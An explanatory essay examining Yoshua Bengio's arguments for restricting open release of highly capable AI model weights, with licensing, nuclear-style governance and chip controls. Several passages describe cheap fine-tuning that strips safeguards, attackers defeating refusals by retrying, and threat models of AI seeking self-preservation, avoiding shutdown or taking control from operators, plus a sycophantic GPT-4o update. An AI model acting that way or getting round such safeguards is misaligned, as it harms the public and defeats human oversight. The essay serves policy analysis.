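# Yoshua Bengio's Case for Limiting Open Release of Highly Capable AI Models

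## What has Bengio asked governments to restrict?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on AI's capabilities and risks for governments, and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI like nuclear power*).

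Since 2023 Bengio has argued that companies should not be free to publish the most capable AI models for anyone to download. He has long supported open-source software, and his proposals would not restrict most of it.

### Weights and open release

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program gives useful answers. The weights contain nearly everything the model has learned. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, the model is closed, and customers send it requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. If the company posts the weights online, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy. In October 2026, the eight highest-ranked models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed, with open models a few months behind, according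 to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a small amount of new data. Businesses fine-tune models to suit their own work, but other people do it to remove safeguards, the training and filters that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, lists the removal of safeguards among the risks of open release, along with the inability to recall a model once it is out.

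Programmers who publish ordinary open-source software release source code that others can read, check and correct. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and developers who publish weights often withhold the training data, so outsiders can run and alter the model but not rebuild it. Strictly, "open-source AI" means a model published with its code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. Bengio often says "open source" when he means open weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, called the phrase a misnomer at a US Senate hearing in July 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He said open source normally means small developers improving their work quickly, whereas in AI large companies were spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then giving up control of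 it.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Bengio testified beside Amodei on 25 July. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, asked the witnesses what threatened the 2024 election. Amodei talked about deepfakes and propaganda, and recommended watermarking, a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI output. Bengio agreed but noted that some companies had already published their models' weights, and that the people running those models would not all obey a watermarking law. Training such a model cost about a hundred million dollars, he said, but someone could very cheaply tune a public one to behave like an internet troll or to make more powerful deepfakes.

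Bengio told the senators he did not know how to fix this. Blumenthal invited suggestions anyway, and Bengio answered that one immediate fix was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He said governments could act on this because very few companies were able to make such models.

Taken literally, this is the broadest restriction he has proposed. It sets no capability threshold, using only the word "large", and the harm under discussion was election manipulation, which is well short of catastrophe. But it was a quick answer to a follow-up question, and he gave a more careful one later in the same hearing. Blumenthal had brought up Meta's LLaMA models and a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that a group had altered to make sexual images of people without their consent. Bengio replied that dangerous releases were "a tiny minority of all the code that's open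 source". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he wanted the government to define a dangerous system, because the companies that had just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House probably each defined it differently. The definition would change over time, and developers would have to carefully evaluate future models against it before release.

He also asked universities to set up ethics review boards for AI, like those in biology and medicine. Academics could rarely afford to train large models, but a rich bad actor might take their published code and scale it up.

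### Licences above a threshold

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, submitted for the same hearing, fitted these ideas into a larger scheme. He named four factors that determine whether an AI system can do major harm, and that governments can influence:

- **Access:** who may use or modify a powerful system, and under what duties and oversight.
- **Misalignment:** how far the system's behaviour departs from what its operators intend and from society's values.
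- **Raw intellectual power:** how capable the system is, which depends on its algorithms, its computing resources and its data.
- **Scope of actions:** how much the system can affect the world, directly or through people, and how well society can limit the damage.

Bengio first asked governments to restrict access to highly capable AI models. He pointed out that very few people are allowed to fly passenger jets or hold national security clearances, and that the authorities choose them for their skill and trustworthiness. With an open release, no one selects who can use the model.

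Bengio proposed that, beyond "a critical threshold of competency", only licensed individuals and organisations should have access to trained models or their source code. This goes much further than a ban on posting weights. It also covers code, and it would require licences for people working with highly capable systems, even on models that never leave the company.

Bengio himself raised the problem that a licensing scheme can easily leave a handful of corporations holding all the licences. He proposed requiring "a substantial fraction" of the licensed organisations to spread the benefits, through public funding or an obligation to serve the global public good. He did not say how large the fraction should be or how a government would choose those organisations.

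Bengio also proposed a milder measure than the licence, under which developers would have to register any advanced model trained with more than a set amount of computation, though he did not give a figure. In an interview with Obsolete that autumn, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he said a government could revoke the registration of a model that broke its basic rules. His testimony also called for a stricter measure, using criminal law to restrict or prohibit the development and deployment of systems with dangerous capabilities.

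### Who must prove what

The testimony left it unclear how an authority would decide that a model was safe enough. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), prepared for a Senate forum on 6 December, put the burden of proof on the developer. A company that means to build a system capable of catastrophe, whether through misuse or through loss of control (AI acting against human intentions when people can no longer stop it), would have to demonstrate its safety before full training and deployment, just as a drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. Until then the regulator would treat the system as unsafe. Bengio rejected the alternative of relying on government testers to find problems. Making companies supply the proof would give them a strong reason to pay for safety research.

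Bengio's clearest rule on openness, in the same statement, is that a regulator, not a company's chief executive, should decide whether a powerful frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) may be open-sourced. He offered this as a way of balancing the pros and cons, so the regulator could allow open release.

The developer of a closed model has to show that the system is safe as the company runs it. A developer who wants to publish the weights would presumably have to show that the model stays safe after strangers have fine-tuned it, which is much harder. Bengio did not draw out this consequence, but he wrote that current safety protections "seem to be easily undone". While that remains true, his two rules together may come close to a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models.

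Regulators applying a rule before training also can't yet know what the model will be able to do, so Bengio proposed using compute as a stand-in. Because the most capable systems of 2023 had all needed extensive training, he argued, regulators could be reasonably confident that models trained with little compute needed looser control. He considered President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report the largest training runs, an important first step, but objected that it imposed no controls. He said the compute threshold would have to change as AI became more efficient and safety better understood, but again gave no number.

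### Where today's models fall

In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote that open-sourcing AI systems might "plausibly currently be more beneficial than detrimental to safety", because academics could use open models for safety research and existing systems did not yet seem powerful enough to be catastrophically dangerous. He expected the balance to change as capabilities approached the human level, and thought it obvious that democratically chosen governments, rather than company CEOs, should then decide where to draw the line. He found it harder to say whether freely sharing knowledge is always good, a question he called painful.

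The essay also described two possible alternatives to open release for the most advanced systems, both meant to keep some of the scrutiny that openness provides. Trustworthy researchers could examine the code under technical controls that prevent them from taking a copy, and developers could be required to include outside interests in their governance.

Bengio's 2023 advice to "avoid releasing more" and his 2024 essay addressed different harms, so the essay is not necessarily a retreat, even though he was more relaxed about open models after they had grown stronger. In 2023 he was answering a question about trolls and deepfakes, for which a fairly modest model is enough. In 2024 he was weighing the effect on safety research against the chance of catastrophe, and by that measure a model has to be far more capable before keeping it closed is justified. He never said whether he still wanted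 the election-related restriction.

Bengio's emphasis had changed again by April 2026. Anthropic had just built Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and had given access only to a small group of firms. Bengio told Fortune that open models could ultimately become more dangerous than a system like Mythos, according to Nolan's (2026) paraphrase in *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and Bengio estimated that the leading Chinese models, many of them open, were only about six months behind their American counterparts. He still said that open systems offer transparency and democratic benefits.

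Bengio was warning about where open models were heading, and Nolan does not report him naming one that should have stayed closed. Anthropic has been more specific, according to *Media Monitor*. In September 2026 it argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is some reason to be cautious about its judgement.

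Bengio was also unhappy with how Anthropic had handled its closed model. He told Fortune that private individuals should not be "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else", and he wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions. His objection to company discretion therefore applies whether a firm shares its model with everyone or only with a few chosen customers.

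In his most prominent recent proposal, Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, with compulsory liability insurance (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, 23 September 2026). Before training a system, and again before deploying it, developers would have to convince outside experts that doing so was safe. The proposal does not mention open weights, but it would presumably cover open releases as well as closed products, since publishing the weights is one way of deploying a model. At another UN event that week, he argued that AI safety cannot be reduced to cybersecurity, monitoring or rules about release, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). If an AI system is capable enough and has goals its makers did not intend, it can be dangerous before anyone releases it.

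### A threshold without a number

Since the 2023 hearing, Bengio has wanted a public authority to make the decision, and only for the most capable systems. His estimate of how close open models are to needing restriction has changed. He describes the threshold as the point at which a system could be catastrophic in the wrong hands or reaches human-level ability. In these statements, he does not give a test score, or a compute figure of his own, above which a model must stay closed.

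He leaves it vague because, he told the senators, nobody could know in 2023 what rules would be needed one, two or three years later. He wanted Congress to create an agile agency and let it adapt the rules. That is a sensible way to write a law about a fast-moving technology, but a developer cannot work out from Bengio's proposals whether a particular model may be published. Only the regulator could settle that, and in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter of 8 October to researchers at the leading AI companies, Bengio (2026) wrote that he did not believe governments were on track to regulate sufficiently in time.

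## Why does Bengio think open release becomes dangerous as models improve?

Bengio can leave his threshold vague because his argument is about a trend. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that the chance of catastrophe from a technology depends on several factors, including how powerful it is, how autonomously it acts and how many people can use it. Publishing a model's weights brings the number of possible users close to its maximum. This does little harm while models are weak, but the same release policy becomes more dangerous as they improve, even if nothing else changes.

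### The steps of the argument

Bengio's first concern is that a capable model could give attackers expertise they lack. Anyone can download software, whereas very few people can get nuclear material or the equipment to make a bomb from it. Since ChatGPT, people have also been able to instruct an AI system in ordinary language, without knowing how to program. In biology, individuals can already order custom proteins and microbes, so knowledge is one of the main things a would-be attacker lacks. A model could supply that knowledge without being good at everything. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate forum, Bengio gave the example of an AI that could design a lethal and highly transmissible virus but struggled with other tasks. He also worried about hacking, because existing defences are meant for single pieces of code that a human has carefully crafted, and AI could launch a vast variety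 of them at once.

Safeguards are meant to block such requests, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filters off, and the trained refusals are not much harder to remove. Bengio told the forum that removing the protections on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, had taken little effort and "only a few hundred dollars." In his 2024 essay, he acknowledged that people also trick closed models into misbehaving, but he thought attacks on open models were much easier to find.

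He acknowledged in the same essay that fine-tuning takes technical skill. Only one person needs that skill, though, because that person can post the altered model for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026; first released September 2025), which Bengio co-wrote with 21 others, reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards.

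A company that finds a fault in a closed model can repair or withdraw it. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Nobody can reliably stop people from using copies that already exist. Bengio is especially concerned about faults discovered only after release, when attackers can exploit them and the developer can no longer respond.

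Bengio also thinks that careless people, not only malicious ones, could turn a released model into a system that nobody controls. The cost of training a frontier model from scratch limits who can make that mistake. With a finished model to start from, he told the forum, developing uncontrollable AI by accident would probably become "much easier and cheaper". He described three ways a system might acquire dangerous goals. Someone might order it to preserve itself above all else, and some AI researchers have said publicly that they would like to see AI replace humanity. Developers might fail to instil the goals they intended, because nobody knows how to do that reliably. Or a system trained with rewards might pursue the reward itself and take control from its operators to get it. A regulator who watches for very large training runs would miss the development of such systems from released models,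 because fine-tuning needs so little computation.

This last step is the most speculative, and Bengio admitted that there is a limit to how confident anyone can be about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a lab. Events in 2026 also complicate it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models built by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real computer systems during security tests that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, concluded that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from misuse of public models (quoted in UKTN's *NCSC concerned over unsanctioned actions of frontier AI models*, 2026). Keeping weights private can therefore prevent only those cases of loss of control that strangers might cause by modifying a model.

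### What better safeguards could change

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models. Their survey shows roughly which steps in Bengio's argument engineers might weaken.

The most promising work would stop models from supplying expertise by filtering dangerous material out of their training data. An attacker would then have to teach the model something new instead of unlocking existing knowledge. Researchers have used filtering to significantly reduce models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computation that training took, although it also discarded many harmless documents. But another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The method also seems to work better on whole fields of science than on a model's attitudes, such as its readiness to refuse harmful requests. And a model without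 knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

It is unclear whether filtering can help prevent hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of how software fails. A model that could not help attackers might also be useless to defenders.

Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove. Adversarial fine-tuning has repeatedly undone the leading methods within dozens of training steps, and independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at best. Some models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps, but even an attack that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal sufficiently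 difficult. On these figures, the few hundred dollars that Bengio mentioned in 2023 would still be more than enough to remove the safeguards.

A developer can reduce the need for a recall by releasing the model in stages, to a small group first, and watching for unexpected uses before posting the weights. In more technical versions of staged release, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own servers, ties the model to particular secure hardware, or releases it in encrypted form. Users cannot run the whole model independently in any of these cases, so these are stages on the way to open release and not a substitute for it. Other researchers are working on ways to trace which models descend from which. This would help show where altered copies had spread, but it would not remove them or restore control of an uncontrolled system.

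Few developers report doing much of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the developers mentioned curating their data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Developers may have taken precautions without writing about them. *Beyond the Binary* also found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

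Better engineering could plausibly weaken Bengio's argument about biological risks, at least for a while, but it would help less with hacking, loss of control or the problem of recalling released models. The paper he co-wrote does not conclude that open release should stop. He and his co-authors expect a good future to include both open and closed models, and they want safeguards partly so that open models can avoid a backlash.

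### The risk formula

In the June 2023 FAQ, Bengio tried to break the overall danger into questions that experts could answer separately. He asked them to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and its regulations do not change in relevant ways:

- **PA:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI, one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a cost that a midsize company could afford.
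- **PB:** given A, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **PC:** given A, someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **PD:** given A, and given B or C, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

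The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle term is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. With invented values of 50% for PA, 40% for PB, 50% for PC and 80% for PD, the middle term is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7%. Bengio did not supply values, but suggested polling experts and averaging the result over the range of their answers.

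He added that a thousandfold cut in access would lower the total risk nearly a thousandfold. He did not explain why, but B and C both concern whether *someone* will do something, which depends on how many people have the opportunity.

Suppose that A has happened, that *N* people can use the AI, and that each has the same small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe that defences fail to stop. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The numbers below are invented to test his remark and are not estimates of the real risk.

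| Chance per user | Risk with 1,000,000 users | Risk with 1,000 users | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | about 9.5% | about 0.01% | about 950-fold |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 99.995% | about 1% | about 100-fold |

Bengio's remark holds in the top row. When the total risk is low, it grows almost in proportion to the number of users, so removing 99.9% of them removes nearly 99.9% of the risk. In the bottom row, catastrophe is close to certain with a million users, and most of them could lose access before the total risk fell much. Cutting the number of users a thousandfold lowers the risk only about a hundredfold, from near certainty to 1%, but this is a far larger absolute reduction than in the top row.

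The calculation rests on three assumptions, each of which could fail. One is that users act independently. That may be roughly true of criminals acting alone, but every copy of a model shares any dangerous flaw in its weights, so a thousand users could be almost as likely to trigger it as a million. The remark is therefore more convincing for deliberate misuse (B) than for loss of control (C).

For the restriction to work as well as the table suggests, the people who keep access must also be no riskier than average. It could work better than that, because Bengio's licensing scheme is supposed to select safer people, or worse if thieves and hostile governments get access anyway.

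Finally, the argument assumes that restricting open release would not weaken society's defences. Many supporters of open models would reject this assumption because they expect the people who lose access to do much of the defensive work.

### Would good AIs defeat bad ones?

The objection is that most people are well-intentioned, so if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would outnumber the bad ones and win. Taking away public access would then disarm the majority, while criminals and rogue states would get the technology anyway.

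In the FAQ, Bengio accepted that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one, and wrote that access needs to be limited only for superhuman systems that are not demonstrably safe. He conceded that restricting the flow of information would also slow defensive research, but expected rogue groups working in secret to have less money and fewer top scientists. He worried most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm and, for a time, has a system so far ahead of all the others that their number would matter little.

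In the first of two more replies in his 2024 essay, Bengio argued that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the owner's AI will behave well. A system given an innocent goal by a well-meaning person can still pursue harmful subgoals, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The number of well-meaning owners is therefore a poor guide to the number of AIs that will behave well.

He also argued that a minority can win if the attacker has the advantage, and that a rogue AI could choose a weapon that gives it that advantage. His main example was a pathogen, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once, and which spreads exponentially while the defenders look for a cure. Human armies rarely use such weapons because the disease may infect their own side, but an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity would not have that reason to hold back.

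The objection assumes that an AI will share its owner's goodwill, and Bengio's reply on that point is hard to answer while nobody can reliably align an AI. His reply about pathogens is narrower, since it shows only that attackers would have the advantage with some weapons. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that attackers also have the advantage in hacking, at least for now. As Martin summarises the argument, an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and the attacker loses little when an attempt fails. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent, so a human has to weigh each action. Giving everyone an equally good model would not remove that handicap, although Chismon treats it as a research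 problem rather than a permanent one.

### Six months to prepare

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk from superintelligent AI seriously, is neutral on open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he points out that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If the closed models are aligned and the open ones prove dangerous, the closed models will have had six months to warn people, prepare defences and plan a strategy. Even after that, he expects defenders to have the advantage.

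Bengio cited the same six-month gap in April as a reason for alarm. The two uses are compatible, because a lead helps only if people act on it. Alexander's argument also depends on the closed models being aligned, which he says nobody currently knows how to achieve. The lead also varies by task. An article in Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released within about two months of the closed models it was compared with. The model performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

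Alexander finds human misuse more troubling than a takeover by open models, but he still opposes putting political effort into a ban in advance. He thinks people resist making sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after a small one. He predicts that criminals will use open models to hack companies, causing billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will ban open weights long before the internet collapses. He expects the same with biological attacks, since AI will make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly.

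On 24 November, the UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The attackers combined software built for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to models that run on a company's servers. One of these testing tools, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

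An AI-assisted attack can require little skill. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike on a case from Argentina in which an attacker named a healthcare organisation as the target and asked a model to find a way in. The attacker gave no guidance on method, and the model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Loui said that attackers find the safeguards on older open models such as DeepSeek's easy to overcome, often just by starting a new session and trying again, so many attackers evidently do not need to fine-tune the models.

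This supports Bengio's points about expertise and weak safeguards, but it does not show catastrophic capability. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but also noisy enough for defenders to detect. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access, so its findings cannot show how much closing the weights would have helped.

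So far, the harm has been costly but limited, which fits the first half of Alexander's forecast. The political reaction he expects has not yet come. The attacks also raise a doubt about his six months, because they exploited known flaws that organisations should already have patched, which suggests that many defenders do not use the time they have. They may soon need that time, because on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models stay about six months behind the frontier, anyone may be able to download a model with comparable ability by the middle of 2027.

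Waiting is also easier to defend for hacking, because attacks are frequent and the damage builds up in public view. Alexander concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that it could go from making them slightly deadlier to making them enormously deadlier before anyone attempts one. He thinks this is unlikely and expects hacking alone to get governments' attention first. If he is wrong, the first warning could be the catastrophe Bengio wants to prevent.

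## How far does Bengio accept nuclear-style governance?

At the July 2023 Senate hearing, Bengio asked the senators a question he had borrowed from Geoffrey Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" Senator Blumenthal thought the comparison was apt, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript.

Almost everyone would say no, which means accepting that openness should have a limit somewhere. But because the danger is assumed, the question doesn't help in deciding whether a particular AI model is dangerous enough to keep closed. It also leaves out the benefits of release. A bomb has essentially one use, while people use the same AI model to write software, study diseases and defend computer networks. Blumenthal himself said that AI made him think of atomic energy as well as bombs.

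In his 2024 essay, Bengio used a closer comparison, asking whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Like a model's weights, a sequence is information that anyone can copy, and scientists might have good uses for it. But this example, too, starts from something everyone already agrees is dangerous.

Hinton's question also raises a difficulty for Bengio. Governments can control nuclear bombs largely because making one takes scarce material and large industrial plants. If anyone could copy a bomb the way they copy software, the case for control would be stronger, but inspectors would have very little to inspect.

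Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified beside Bengio, applied the nuclear analogy to liability. He imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and a customer who bought several pounds of it and made a bomb. Russell said some of the liability should rest with the company, even if the packet advised against using more than three ounces in one place. By the same reasoning, a developer could not escape responsibility for an open model just by publishing it with terms of use. Russell made the point tentatively, saying it was not completely clear where liability should lie. Liability might deter a large company from a careless release, but it would still leave developers free to publish, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale Bengio fears.

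### What he takes from nuclear control

Nuclear governance includes arms treaties between rival states, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons, and national licences for power plants. Bengio has drawn on all of these. In September 2026 he was still calling for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). His more detailed proposals date mostly from 2023:

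- A worldwide treaty, with a UN agency "akin to the IAEA" to standardise rules on access, cybersecurity, safety and fairness. In his July testimony, Bengio wanted domestic regulators to enforce the minimum standards and trade barriers to put pressure on countries that did not comply.
- Tracking of frontier models and of the hardware needed to train them. "Governments know where uranium is," Bengio wrote in his December statement, and he thought they should know the same about very advanced models, including whether anyone was using them in dangerous ways.
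- Restricted access to superhuman AI that nobody has shown to be safe. In the FAQ, Bengio compared this to the limits on nuclear technology, guns and planes. He wanted a committee, not one person, to decide what to ask such a system in its first tests, under procedures as rigorous as those for handling nuclear bombs.
- Development of the most powerful systems by neutral international organisations, which he described in the FAQ as "a combination of IAEA and CERN for AI". CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of very large experiments.

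The last proposal goes well beyond the IAEA's role of inspecting reactors that others run. Bengio's organisations would build the most powerful AI themselves and use it to help defend against rogue systems. They would also be more secretive than CERN, which publishes its results, because Bengio would withhold the code, the weights and some of the engineering tricks.

Bengio also uses nuclear history to answer people who say that a technology can't be regulated before it exists. He noted in the FAQ that people proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, decades before anyone could build a bomb, and that international rules on biological agents do not depend on knowing the exact pathogen.

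Bengio's testimony asked for a level of scrutiny beyond that of the pharmaceutical, transport or nuclear industries. The nuclear standard is already hard to match. Russell told the senators that reactor designers originally had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the figure had since risen to a million years and then 10 million. Designers could meet these standards because they understood the materials and designs scientifically, but he said the understanding of AI systems was still in its infancy.

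This may be why Bengio turns so often to medicine and aviation. A drug company can use trials to show that a medicine is acceptably safe without fully understanding how it works. Nolan reports that when Bengio proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration in April 2026, he also wanted governments, especially the American one, to make companies responsible for ensuring that their models do not inadvertently harm critical infrastructure in other countries. But drug approval is a better guide for closed systems than for open ones, because open models can be modified after release, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval.

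### Why models are harder to track than uranium

Bengio's tracking proposal works only if the most capable models stay closed. He wrote in the December 2023 statement that once a developer publishes a frontier model, nobody knows where all the copies are, so nobody can report their locations to the government. He also wanted regulators to have a secure off-switch for dangerous systems, which would be of little use against copies on many private machines. Governments would therefore have to restrict open release of these models before they could rely on nuclear-style monitoring to manage the risk.

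In the 2024 essay, Bengio named two conditions for a treaty to succeed. The parties need a common interest, which here is avoiding human extinction, and each must be able to verify that the others are complying. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat as well. Bengio thought governments might come to see the common interest as they understood the risks better. He was more worried about verification, because AI is mostly software, which is easy to modify and hide.

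Bengio recommended studying the Baruch Plan as an example of how treaties can fail. In 1946 the United States proposed to put dangerous atomic activities everywhere under an international authority with powers of inspection, and to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and wanted the Americans to disarm first. He found the episode particularly interesting because the Americans were, in his words, offering to share nuclear weapons research with their rival.

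Bengio did not spell out a lesson from the Baruch Plan, but the dispute over who should go first could easily recur with AI. A country leading in AI might ask others to accept inspections while it kept its lead, and they would have to trust it to accept the same limits later. The plan's failure also shows that having physical, traceable material is not enough to produce an agreement. Negotiators on AI would face the same political problem without such material to track.

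### Controls built into chips

In the same essay, Bengio proposed controlling hardware to address the verification problem. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them, so chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. He described proposals for chips that nobody could hide and that would run only code approved by an authority the parties had chosen together. If the controls worked, a government could not secretly train a forbidden model on these chips, so its rivals would not have to rely on its assurances.

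Bengio saw two ways that controls on chips could fail. One was that researchers might find a training method that needs many orders of magnitude less computation, letting developers do without the controlled chips. He thought this possible but far from certain.

The other weakness is that chip controls restrict the training of new models, but running or fine-tuning a finished model is cheap and does not require the latest chips. Anyone who obtained the weights, whether stolen or published by the developer, could therefore avoid the controls. Bengio concluded that companies approaching human-level AI must quickly adopt very strong cyber and physical security. A treaty based on chip controls would presumably also have to stop its members from publishing the weights of the models it covered.

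The nuclear comparison is weakest on theft because stolen model weights, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied any number of times. Security would therefore have to stop almost every attempted theft for as long as the model remained dangerous. Bengio recommended layering many imperfect protections and did not claim that chip controls would be sufficient.

Bengio also does not seem to regard verification as solved. According to a summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he said in an April 2026 interview that treaties between powers that distrust each other, such as the United States and China, would need more technical research on verification.

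### An agreement with China

Bengio told Fortune in April 2026 that any meaningful global response would have to include an agreement with China. He had similarly told the senators in 2023 that every country should follow some basic safety rules and that talks should start with China. But he wanted to develop countermeasures against rogue AI only with allies, and to keep some of that research classified.

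China matters even more for open models than for AI in general. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States alone banned open release, people everywhere could still download the Chinese models. Hedlin concludes that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will cede the global ecosystem to China.

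This objection is strong against an American ban but weaker against Bengio's proposal, which has always included an international agreement. Hedlin's remedy also would not remove the danger that concerns Bengio. A safer American model might attract most ordinary users, but attackers could still use whichever model suited them best.

It is uncertain whether China would agree. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance development and security. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, but he also called for stronger awareness of risk and for "security and controllability". China's rules on generative AI require equal emphasis on development and security. Webster disagrees with observers who took the speech to mean that China had chosen openness whatever the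 risks. China could therefore still agree, though a government that wants AI to be controllable at home might refuse foreign inspection.

Bengio's proposals could make an agreement harder to reach. He believes democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies, and in December 2023 he wanted the defensive frontier labs to be in liberal democracies. China would then have to accept limits on its own models while its rivals jointly built the most powerful ones. Most countries without nuclear weapons accepted a similarly unequal bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. In the 2024 essay, Bengio similarly offered poorer countries a share of AI's benefits and a promise that nobody would use it to dominate them. But China is already a leading AI power, so its position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1946, and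 it may want much more than a share of the benefits.

### Who would hold the closed models?

Senator Josh Hawley told the 2023 hearing that control of AI by "just a handful of companies and governments" was a huge problem. Limiting open release could make this problem worse. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic chose the first companies to receive Claude Mythos. All were American technology firms, and the Bank of England had to press for access on behalf of British banks. Nolan reports that Bengio asked about "all the countries that didn't get access". Open release would have given the model to the banks immediately, but also to attackers.

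Bengio now worries about concentrated power even more than he did in 2023. In April he told 80,000 Hours that people were probably more likely to use AI to build a dictatorship than to lose control of it, because he now saw a technical way to prevent unintentional loss of control. A small group with very powerful AI could watch the population, shape public opinion and develop new weapons. On this view, a badly designed system for keeping models closed could be as dangerous as open release.

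Bengio doubts, though, that open release would spread power very far. He acknowledged in the 2024 essay that it gives more people access, but he expected rising training costs to leave very few organisations able to build the most advanced systems. A company that publishes one model can also keep its next one private.

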